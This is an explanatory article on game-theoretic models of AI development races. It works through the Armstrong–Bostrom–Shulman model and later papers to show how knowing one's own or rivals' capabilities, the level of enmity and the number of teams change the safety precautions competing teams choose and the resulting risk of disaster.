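# How information about competitors' capabilities changes safety in models of AI development races

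## What is the race model, and what can its teams know?

An AI race is a competition in which several companies or states each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Most of this work starts from the worry that a team may take fewer precautions in order to finish first, because precautions require time and money. If its system then goes wrong, everybody suffers, including the careful teams. A less obvious question is how a team's level of precaution depends on what it knows about its rivals' abilities and its own.

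AI companies already face a trade-off between safety and speed. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the wait probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*. Amodei was answering a critic and had a reason to make the loss sound large, but the wait almost certainly shortened the lead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability, because tests and staged releases lower the risk but also slow a team down. Competition makes teams less willing to accept the delay. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,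 note that a firm may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed even if it holds back itself.

Uncertainty about a rival's progress was a problem before AI. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount that the physicist Edward Teller, who worked on the first atomic bomb, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He urged the US government to delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

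*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of this problem for AI, and much of the later work builds on it. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, released the paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in volume 31 in 2016. Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, according to MIRI's *New Paper* notice. The paper is very short, and its model is simple enough to keep in mind all at once.

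### The set-up

There are n teams. Each has a capability x, which stands for how good it is at building the technology before it cuts any corners. Capabilities are independent random draws from the range between 0 and a maximum μ, and every value in the range is equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level:

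score = x − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that the AI works. With probability 1 − s, the project ends in disaster.

The capability range μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that gives up all its precautions adds 1 to its score, whatever μ is. If μ is 0.5, two teams' capabilities differ by at most 0.5, so the weaker team can always overtake a fully cautious rival by giving up slightly more than half of its safety. If μ is 10, the capabilities of two randomly drawn teams differ by more than 1 in 81% of cases, and in those cases the weaker team cannot catch a fully cautious leader even by giving up all its precautions.

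What the teams want depends on a single number, the enmity e. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For two teams, i and j, Emery-Xu and colleagues put the payoffs in one formula (they write η where Armstrong and colleagues write e). Team i can expect

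s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − e) × s_j × P(j wins)

where P stands for probability.

A team may prefer a riskier win to a safe loss. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, enmity is 0.5, and both start with complete safety. Their scores are 0 and −0.1, so the stronger team wins without risk of disaster, and the payoffs are 1 and 0.5. If the weaker team lowers its safety to 0.85, its score rises to 0.05 and it wins instead. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the chance that its AI works. The stronger team's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.425 (an 85% chance of getting 0.5), and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 15%. The combined expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.275, but the weaker team still has reason to take the risk because it considers only its own payoff.

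More generally, a team prefers winning at safety level s to losing to a rival with safety level r whenever s is greater than (1 − e) × r. With no enmity (e = 0), a team would rather lose to a safer rival than win at lower safety. With e = 1, a loss is worth nothing, so the team prefers any win that has some chance of success.

The stronger team can respond by lowering its own safety to 0.94, which raises its score to 0.06 and puts it back in front. The weaker team can then go to 0.83, for a score of 0.07, and still be better off than if it lost. Armstrong and colleagues have this sort of repeated undercutting in mind when they write of a race to the bottom.

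The model is this small because it leaves a great deal out. The main simplifications are as follows.

- Each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others and without seeing what they choose. Fudenberg and Koh accordingly class the model as a static game with once-and-for-all decisions.
- Capability never changes. A team cannot invest more, learn from a rival or catch up over time, and the only thing it can do about its score is to change its safety level.
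- Only the winner's safety counts. If a reckless team causes a disaster before anyone else finishes, then by definition that team has won the race.
- There is no luck in who wins. The highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Chance comes in only when capabilities are drawn at the start and when the winner's AI works or fails at the end.
- All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, and it never exceeds 1. (An enmity above 1 would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.)
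- Safety has a constant price. Each unit of it costs one unit of score, for strong and weak teams alike.

Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements to the model, including fuzzy information about capability, levels of enmity that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They considered the simple version enough to give useful insights.

### What counts as a solution

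Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium to work out which safety levels the teams will choose. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a better result by changing only their own strategy.

Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both care more about being together than about the shop. If both go to the first shop, neither gains by leaving for the second alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if both go to the second, so a game can have more than one stable outcome. A stable outcome also need not be anyone's ideal, and in a race it can be much worse than that. In the 2013 paper's abstract, each team takes "the correct amount of safety precautions", where "correct" means only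 best for that team, given what the others do. All the teams might be better off if they could agree to be more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach an equilibrium through a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others until none would gain by a further move. The model doesn't include these steps, since every team chooses only once.

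The definition needs an extension when teams do not know everything. A team that cannot see its rival's capability cannot tell which safety level the rival will pick, so it cannot work out a best reply. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I–III* (Harsanyi, 1967) addresses this by treating the game as if it began with a lottery that settles all the unknown facts. Each player sees only part of the result, but everyone knows the odds. In the race, the lottery is the draw of capabilities. A team sees its own number and knows that each rival's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.

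A strategy is now a rule, s(x), which gives a safety level for every capability x the team might have drawn. The team will use the rule at only one value of x, but the whole rule matters because its rivals don't know that value and have to allow for all of them. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such rules in which each team's rule is the best it can follow on average, given the others' rules and its beliefs about their capabilities. Since the teams are alike before the draw, Armstrong and colleagues look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all teams use the same rule.

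### Three states of knowledge

The race has three versions, which differ only in what the teams know about capabilities. In all three, the number of teams, the range μ, the enmity and the rules of the race are common knowledge, and no team sees a rival's safety level before choosing its own. "Public information" therefore refers to capabilities, not safety levels.

Under no information, a team knows no one's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote how a team could know its resources but not its capability. People and organisations had a fairly clear idea of their resources and knowledge, but they did not know how hard AI would be to build or which routes were most likely to succeed, so they were in effect ignorant of their own capability. This was a reasonable description of the field in 2013, but it fits less well with a company that already has a powerful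 model and can talk of a lead of several months. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who think mainly of states, treat the condition as a lower bound on what competitors know, since a state is likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. They also separate it from ordinary bad luck in research, which can affect even a team that knows how good it is. Under no information, a team does not know whether its resources help at all.

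Under private information, each team knows its own capability but only the range in which its rivals' capabilities fall. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this closer to real technology races, which often involve closely guarded secrets. Their example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities that most maps omitted and ordinary citizens could not enter.

Under public information, every team knows every team's capability. This can happen because spying makes secrets impossible to keep, or because competitors want to show what they have. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as demonstrations that could deter a rival.

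Armstrong and colleagues found that giving teams more information can raise the risk of disaster, and they call this a special case of an information hazard. The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Many of Bostrom's examples involve information that gives someone a new power to do harm, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The race model is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot judge the distance and so cannot reliably swerve at the last moment. An opponent who understands this does better to give way, so the blindfolded driver gains by knowing less. In the race, information can do harm without anyone stealing a design,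 if a team learns where it stands and finds that a different amount of risk is now worth taking.

### A running example

In a race between two teams with μ = 2 and an enmity of e = 1, each team values only its own success. If one draw gives them capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, the stronger team's lead (written Δ) is 0.4. If another gives them 1.8 and 0.3, the lead is 1.5. Leads of 0.4 or less are fairly common, occurring in 36% of draws, while leads of at least 1.5 occur in only about 6%.

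In the close draw, a leader with complete safety scores 0.2, and the weaker team can outscore it with any safety level below 0.6. In the lopsided draw, a leader with complete safety scores 0.8, and the weaker team would score only 0.3 even with no precautions.

The condition determines how much of this the teams can see. The table gives the probability each team assigns to being the more capable of the two.

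| Team's capability | Rival's capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 60% | certain, ahead by 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 50% | 40% | zero, behind by 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 50% | 90% | certain, ahead by 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 50% | 15% | zero, behind by 1.5 |

With no information, all four teams are in the same position, and the draw can't affect what they do. With private information, the team at 1.2 knows that it is probably ahead, but it can't tell whether its rival is at 0.1 or 1.19, so it has to choose one safety level whatever its rival's capability. With public information, it can be more careful against a rival at 0.1 than against one at 1.19.

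## How much safety do teams choose when rivals' capabilities are hidden?

When a team cannot see how capable its rivals are, it faces the same trade-off whether or not it knows its own capability. A small cut in safety makes the team more likely to win, but also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. In equilibrium, either these two effects balance or the team chooses complete safety because any cut would leave it worse off.

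### No information

With no information, every team is in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s. Their scores then rank them by capability, and each team has a 1/n chance of ranking first.

Suppose one team lowers its safety from s to s − ε, where ε is tiny. The cut changes the winner only if the team would have lost to its strongest rival by less than ε. Say that rival has capability y. The team's own capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance that it falls in the strip of width ε just below y is ε/μ. With more rivals, y is probably higher, but the strip is just as wide. The cut therefore adds ε/μ to the chance of winning for any number of teams. (If y is smaller than ε, part of the strip lies below zero, but this is too rare to matter when ε is tiny.)

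Each extra win gives the team an expected payoff of s where it would have had (1 − e)s, an improvement of es. Against this, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The gain and the cost are equal when

es × ε/μ = ε/n

which gives

s = μ/(en)

If μ is en or more, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams choose complete safety. Since all teams choose the same level, the disaster risk is simply 1 − s:

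- 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en
- 0 when μ is en or more

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as the risk a neutral third party would expect if it could not ask the competitors how capable they were.

Safety falls as enmity rises, because a win is then worth more compared with a loss. Safety rises with μ, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If building it is the harder task, a team gains little advantage by cutting precautions. Teams never cut safety to zero while μ is above zero, because winning is worth less as safety falls and worth nothing with no precautions.

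The calculation so far shows only that a *small* change doesn't pay. A team might still gain from a large one, such as giving up most of its safety to make a win nearly certain. With two teams it is easy to check. If one team cuts its safety by d while the other stays put, its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1 − (μ − d)²/(2μ²), as long as d is no more than μ. If it adds d instead, its chance falls to (μ − d)²/(2μ²). With μ = 1 and e = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5, and a team whose rival stays there has these options:

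| Safety level | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 28.1% | 0.211 |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 71.9% | 0.180 |
| 0.00 | 87.5% | 0.000 |

The payoff is highest at 0.5 and falls steadily on either side. Differentiating the payoff with respect to d confirms the same for other values of μ and e. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that there is no other symmetric equilibrium for two teams.

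### Private information

To find the rule s(x) that all teams follow in equilibrium, one first has to know who wins.

The more capable team must have the higher score. Armstrong and colleagues argue that otherwise a strong team would do better to destroy part of its own capability. More directly, a team aiming for a particular score could reach it with one more unit of safety if it had one more unit of capability. The extra safety helps only if the team wins, so extra capability is worth most at the scores that win most often. A more capable team therefore never aims for a lower score than a less capable one. Nor can a whole range of capabilities share one score, because any team in that range could then overtake all the others by cutting its safety slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove the result for two teams.

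The most capable team always wins, as it does with no information. A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have capabilities below x, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

Now suppose this team cuts its safety by ε. Its score goes up by ε, but the number of rivals it overtakes depends on how tightly the scores are packed. If capability rises by one unit, the score rises by 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the safety rule. When s′(x) is 0.5, for instance, a rival with 0.1 more capability is only 0.05 ahead in score. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) higher. The probability density of the strongest rival's capability at x is (n − 1)x^(n−2)/μ^(n−1), so the chance of winning rises by

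ε × (n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x)) μ^(n−1)]

Each of these extra wins is again worth es, because a rival of nearly the same capability has nearly the same safety level. The cost is ε times the probability of winning anyway, ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

e(n − 1) s(x) = x (1 − s′(x))

This is a differential equation, since it links the rule to its own slope. A straight line through zero, s(x) = ax, solves it if e(n − 1)a = 1 − a, so that a = 1/(en − e + 1). The other solutions add a term C/x^(e(n−1)), where C is a constant. That term grows without limit as x approaches zero, which is impossible for a safety level between 0 and 1, so C must be zero. The rule is therefore

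s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

until it reaches 1. It reaches 1 at the capability T = en − e + 1, and every team at or above T chooses complete safety. A team above T would lose by cutting its safety, because in that range a cut pays only if x is less than e(n − 1), and T is already larger than that.

The teams face the same problem as bidders in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Capability corresponds to what the object is worth to the bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to what the winner has left after paying. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves the winner with less. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) studies bidders who also care about what a rival gains, with a weight α that is positive for spite and negative for goodwill. The race matches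 this auction when α = e − 1. Teams at maximum enmity (e = 1) are therefore like ordinary bidders, who care only about their own gain, and teams at any lower enmity are like bidders with some goodwill towards the winner. When values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the paper's formula for the bid becomes the rule above.

The proof also shows that a team can't gain by deviating far from the rule. Suppose a team with capability x behaves as if its capability were z. As z increases, the team's expected payoff changes at the rate (x − z) × g(z), where g(z) is the probability density of the strongest rival's capability at z. The payoff therefore rises until z equals x and falls after that, so the team does best by following the rule for its true capability.

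To get the disaster risk, one averages 1 − s(x) over the winner's capability. The winner is the best of n draws, so its capability has density nx^(n−1)/μ^n. If μ is at most T, no team is above T, and the average runs over the whole range. The best of n draws is nμ/(n + 1) on average, so the risk is

1 − nμ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

If μ is larger than T, only winners below T add to the risk, and the integral from 0 to T gives

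(1/(n + 1)) × (T/μ)^n

In the second formula, (T/μ)^n is the probability that every team's capability is below T, and 1/(n + 1) is the average risk in those races. In every other race, the winner takes full precautions. For example, if there are two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, then T = 2. Both teams are below 2 in a quarter of draws, and a third of those races end in disaster, so the overall risk is 1/12, or about 8%. With no information, the same two teams would run no risk. Under private information, the risk shrinks quickly as μ grows but never reaches zero, because there is always some chance that every team's capability is below T.

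### Why teams take more risk when they know their own capability

The running example has two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1. With no information, the formula gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams are fully safe, but any smaller μ would bring their safety below 1. With private information, T is 2 and the rule is s(x) = x/2.

| Team's capability | Chance of being ahead | Safety, no information | Safety, private information | Score, private information |
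|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The team with capability 1.2 still beats the team with 0.8, but that race now has a 40% risk of disaster. The team with 1.8 still beats the team with 0.3, now with a 10% risk. Averaged over all possible draws, the risk rises from zero to one third.

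The reason is clearest if both teams start at complete safety and then learn their own capabilities. For each unit of safety a team gives up, its chance of winning rises at a rate of 0.5, whatever its capability. But lower safety hurts a team only in the races it would have won anyway, so the loss is larger for more capable teams. The team at 1.8 loses 0.9 per unit and is better off staying safe. The team at 0.3 loses only 0.15, so it does better by reducing safety. A team that doesn't know its capability has to go by the average loss, which is 0.5 and just enough to keep it from reducing safety.

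This explains the weak teams, but the team at 1.8 also chooses less than complete safety, because weaker teams' safety cuts bring their scores closer to its own. When everyone is fully safe, scores range from −1 to 1. Under the equilibrium rule they range from 0 to 1, so scores are twice as close together and a given cut in safety overtakes twice as many rivals. At complete safety, the team at 1.8 has a score of 0.8 and would win 80% of the time, so a cut would gain it 1 per unit and lose it only 0.8. As it lowers its safety, each extra win is worth less and it has more wins to lose. It stops at a safety level of 0.9, where the gain and the loss are both 0.9.

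Races between weak teams are still the most dangerous. A weaker team is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, but it can win only if all its rivals are even weaker. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the risk is therefore high only when every team has low capability. In the running example, a team with capability 0.3 would cause a disaster 85% of the time if it won, but it wins only 15% of its races. Both teams have capability below 1 in only a quarter of draws, but those draws account for half of the overall risk.

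Teams are worse off when each knows its own capability than when neither knows anything about capabilities. Bova and colleagues note that before capabilities are drawn, each team has an equal chance of winning, so its expected payoff depends only on the average safety of the winner. In the running example, that payoff is 0.5 with no information and 0.33 with private information. Even a team that draws a high capability is worse off. With a capability of 1.8, its chance of winning with a safe AI is 90% with no information but 81% with private information. For a team with a capability of 0.3, the chance falls from 15% to about 2%.

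But a team would want to learn its own capability secretly while its rival stayed ignorant. If its rival remained fully safe, a team that learned its capability was 0.3 could lower its safety to 0.65 and raise its expected payoff from 0.15 to 0.21. Every team therefore has a reason to learn its capability, although all of them would do better if none did.

Less enmity always means less risk, as Armstrong and colleagues say, but under private information with a small μ, much of the risk remains even when enmity is almost gone. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of only 0.01, the disaster risk is still 34%, while with no information it is zero. At this enmity, a team with a capability of 0.5 barely minds losing, but it cuts corners to keep a more careless team from winning. Its equilibrium safety level is about 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.62. If it chose complete safety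 instead, it would lose to every rival, including the weaker and more reckless ones it could have beaten, and its payoff would fall to about 0.49.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that weak competitors gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. People who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often. This is weak evidence for the model because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and in their full analysis it was statistically significant only when they accounted for each player's first move. The players could also see each other's moves, so they knew how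 far behind they were, whereas a team with private information knows only that its own capability is low.

Auction experiments are closer to the private-information race, because bidders know their own value but not their rival's. In theory, ordinary bidders in a two-person auction should bid half of what the object is worth to them. Morgan and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Sherman in which people bid about two thirds. If teams in the running example behaved the same way, they would choose a safety level of x/3 instead of x/2, and the disaster risk would rise from 33% to 56%.

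Whether they would do so depends on why people overbid. Morgan and colleagues show that spite and risk aversion explain the results of first-price auctions equally well. Spite could also affect teams in a race, where it would amount to an enmity of 2, above the model's maximum. Risk aversion can lead an auction bidder to accept a smaller profit in return for a better chance of making one, but it would not change a team's choice in the running example. At e = 1 a team either succeeds or gets nothing, so even a very cautious team would maximise its chance of success, as the model already assumes.

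### The number of teams

With no information, an extra team never makes the race safer. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ however many teams there are, but it raises the chance of disaster by only ε/n, because the team's risk-taking matters only if it wins, and with many rivals it will probably lose. At μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams, 33% with three, 50% with four and 60% with five. If μ is large enough, the first few extra teams add no risk, because every team stays fully safe until en exceeds μ.

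With private information, an extra team has two opposing effects on risk. It raises T by e, so all the teams below T choose less safety. But with more teams, the most capable one is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams are safer. Which effect is stronger depends on μ, enmity and the current number of teams. The table shows the private-information risk for e = 0.5 and μ = 4. With no information, the risk would be zero in every row.

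| Teams | T | Chance that every team is below T | Average risk in those races | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 14.1% | 1/3 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 1/4 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1/5 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 23.7% | 1/6 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 44.9% | 1/7 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 100% | 1/8 | 0.125 |

Five teams are therefore slightly safer than two. The risk is lowest with four teams, though only marginally lower than with three, and with six or more it is higher than with two. With enough teams, T exceeds μ, no team is fully safe, and the risk rises towards 1.

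Armstrong and colleagues find that, at the same enmity, five teams are more dangerous than two when μ is low and less dangerous when μ is high. The formulas give a crossover at a μ of about 3.8. At μ = 1, the risk is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. They attribute the reversal to a weak winner becoming less likely as the number of teams grows. This is correct, but it leaves out the rise in T, which is why the values in the table rise again.

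A third team can lower the risk even when μ is low, so their claim that extra teams will certainly make things worse is a little too strong. If μ is small enough that no team is fully safe, a third team lowers the risk whenever enmity is below 1/7. At μ = 1 and e = 0.1, for instance, the risk falls from 39% with two teams to 37.5% with three. With so little enmity, adding a team hardly changes T, and the winner's higher capability has the larger effect.

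Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the separated teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. Their case for mergers is strongest when μ is small or there are already many teams. In the table, a merger from seven teams to six cuts the risk by about half, while one from three to two raises it by half. In these figures, a merger only reduces the number of draws by one. A real merger would also pool the two groups' skills and might well produce a stronger team than either, which would give it a further reason to be careful under private information.

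## How much safety does the leader choose when every capability is public?

When every capability is public, the most capable team (the leader) and the team behind it both know who is ahead and by how much. In Armstrong and colleagues' solution, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ, and the enmity, e.

The second team is Δ behind in capability, so it can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win with a safety level just under s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

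s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

As long as the leader wins, its expected payoff is its own safety level, so it wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Its safety is therefore

- Δ/e when Δ is less than e
- 1 when Δ is e or more

If overtaking the leader isn't worthwhile for the second team, it isn't worthwhile for any team further behind. Such a team would have to give up even more safety to win, and it gains just as much from the leader's success as the second team does.

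Small leads are very dangerous under this rule. In the earlier example, two teams with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5 start at complete safety and undercut each other. They have no reason to stop until the leader's safety falls to 0.2. At that point, the second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.1. If it loses, it expects 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it no longer gains by overtaking. The race now has an 80% risk of disaster, and the teams' combined expected payoff has fallen from 1.5 to 0.3.

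### What the second team does

Armstrong and colleagues do not say what safety level the second team chooses, or who wins if scores are equal. Both matter because the teams choose at the same time. If the second team chose complete safety, the leader could also choose complete safety and still win, so it would have no reason to stop at Δ/e. The leader stops there only if the second team has cut its own safety enough to be right behind it.

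Suppose ties go to the leader, the leader's safety is s, and the second team's is s − Δ. The two scores are then equal, so the leader wins. These safety levels are an equilibrium as long as s is not too high.

- If the leader lowers its safety, it still wins, but its AI is less likely to work. If it raises its safety at all, it loses and can expect only (1 − e)(s − Δ), which is less than s. The leader therefore stays where it is.
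- If the second team raises its safety, it still loses and nothing changes. If it lowers its safety, it wins and can expect a little less than s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s. This is no improvement as long as s is at most Δ/e.

The second team's safety can't be negative, so s must be at least Δ. When Δ is less than 1, any safety level for the leader between Δ and the smaller of 1 and Δ/e can therefore be part of an equilibrium. When Δ is 1 or more, the leader is fully safe whatever the second team does. Armstrong and colleagues' rule gives the safest equilibrium in this range.

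The choice of equilibrium matters most when enmity is low. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, and that whole range is dangerous. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.1, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. If teams always ended up in the most dangerous equilibrium, the leader's safety would equal its lead, Δ, up to a maximum of 1, and lower enmity would not make the race safer.

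### Why the safest equilibrium is the plausible one

In each of the more dangerous equilibria, the second team takes a risk that makes sense only because it is certain to lose. For example, with the same lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be at a safety level of 0.15 and the second team at 0.05. The second team's expected payoff is 0.075 if it loses but would be only 0.05 if it won, so it is competing hard for a win that would leave it worse off.

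It could avoid this at no cost by raising its safety to 0.1. The result depends on what the leader does:

| Leader's safety | Second team at 0.05 | Second team at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | loses | loses, with the same payoff |
| above 0.15, up to 0.20 | wins, expects 0.05 | loses, expects more than 0.075 |
| above 0.20 | wins, expects 0.05 | wins, expects 0.10 |

For the second team, a safety level of 0.1 is never worse than 0.05 and is sometimes better, so 0.05 is "weakly dominated". In general, when Δ is less than e, every safety level below (1 − e)Δ/e is weakly dominated for the second team. If the second team avoids those levels, the leader can set its safety at Δ/e and still win, so only the safest equilibrium remains.

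Economists have studied almost the same problem in price competition. Suppose one firm can make a product for 6 and another can make it for 10. In the textbook answer, the cheaper producer sells to everyone at a price of 10. A price of 8 is also an equilibrium if the other firm offers to sell at about 8 too, but that firm would lose money if any customers accepted. Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, notes that a range of such lower prices is possible, but that only the textbook price remains an equilibrium if firms don't use dominated strategies. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, extends the result to every equilibrium without dominated strategies, including those where firms randomize their prices.

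Adding luck to the race gives another argument for the same equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a version of the two-team race in which the lower score sometimes wins, and prove that it has only one equilibrium in which teams do not randomise. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, and the second team's approaches (1 − e) times that. Because luck always gives the second team some chance of winning, it has to care how safe its own AI would be. It never lets its safety fall below (1 − e) times the leader's, because winning would then be worse for it than losing. This is probably the better reason to accept the rule, since every real race involves some luck.

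At maximum enmity (e = 1), Δ and Δ/e are equal, so no choice between them is needed. The second team gets nothing if it loses, so it gives up all its safety, and the leader's safety equals its lead. In auction terms, the leader bids what the object is worth to its strongest rival. *On the Complete Information First-Price Auction and its Intuitive Solution* calls the corresponding auction result "the intuitive solution".

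The rule that ties go to the leader matters less than it seems. If a coin toss settled ties, the leader would want to be ahead by the smallest possible margin, which doesn't exist. *Solution Set 11*, a set of game theory exercises, reports that a first-price auction in which bidders know each other's values has no equilibrium when ties are random, for the same reason. Blume's solution for price competition also works here. The second team can choose its safety at random from a narrow band just above (1 − e)Δ/e. An exact tie then has zero probability, and the leader still stays at Δ/e because even slightly more safety would create a substantial chance of losing.

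### How large is the lead?

The disaster risk for the race as a whole depends on how often the lead is small. A team with capability x leads by more than Δ if all n − 1 rivals have capabilities below x − Δ, which has probability ((x − Δ)/μ)^(n−1). Averaged over all the values that x might take, this comes to (1/n)(1 − Δ/μ)^n. Any of the n teams could be the one in front, so the probability that the lead is larger than Δ is n times as high:

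(1 − Δ/μ)^n

The rate at which this probability falls as Δ grows is the density of the lead:

n(μ − Δ)^(n−1)/μ^n

With two or more teams, the density is highest at a lead of zero and falls as the lead grows. The average lead is μ/(n + 1).

In a race with lead Δ, the risk is 1 − Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and zero otherwise. If μ is less than e, no lead is ever large enough for complete safety, so the average risk is 1 minus the average lead divided by e:

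1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]

If μ is e or more, leads above e add no risk, and the integral runs only from 0 to e:

1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n]

The last term corrects for the cap on safety. Without this term, the formula would assign a safety level of 2 to a lead of 2e, and such impossible values would offset some of the risk from close races.

When capabilities are public, more enmity or an extra team always raises the risk averaged over all draws. An extra team does so because it makes a lead above any given size less likely. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 42% with two teams, 53% with three, 61% with four and 67% with five. In a single race, however, an extra team changes nothing if it ranks third or lower, and it makes the race safer if it is far better than all the others.

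The effect of a merger also depends on which teams merge. Suppose the merged team is only as capable as the stronger of the two teams that formed it. A merger of the top two teams removes the leader's closest rival and, if there were at least three teams to begin with, doubles the average lead. A merger between two teams further back doesn't change the leader's safety.

### Close races and lopsided races

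In the running example (two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With private information, the leader's safety is half its own capability.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Lead | Leader's safety, private information | Leader's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
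| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Public information makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. When the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8, it raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 60%. When they are 1.8 and 0.3, it lowers the risk from 10% to zero, because the leader can see that its rival cannot catch up.

In this example, public information makes a race safer whenever the rival is less than half as capable as the leader, which happens in exactly half of all draws. But the losses can be larger than the gains, since a leader whose safety was already 0.9 can gain only 0.1, while one with a very close rival can lose nearly all its safety. Leads of 0.4 or less occur in 36% of draws but account for about 70% of the total risk. In a quarter of draws, the lead is at least 1 and there is no risk.

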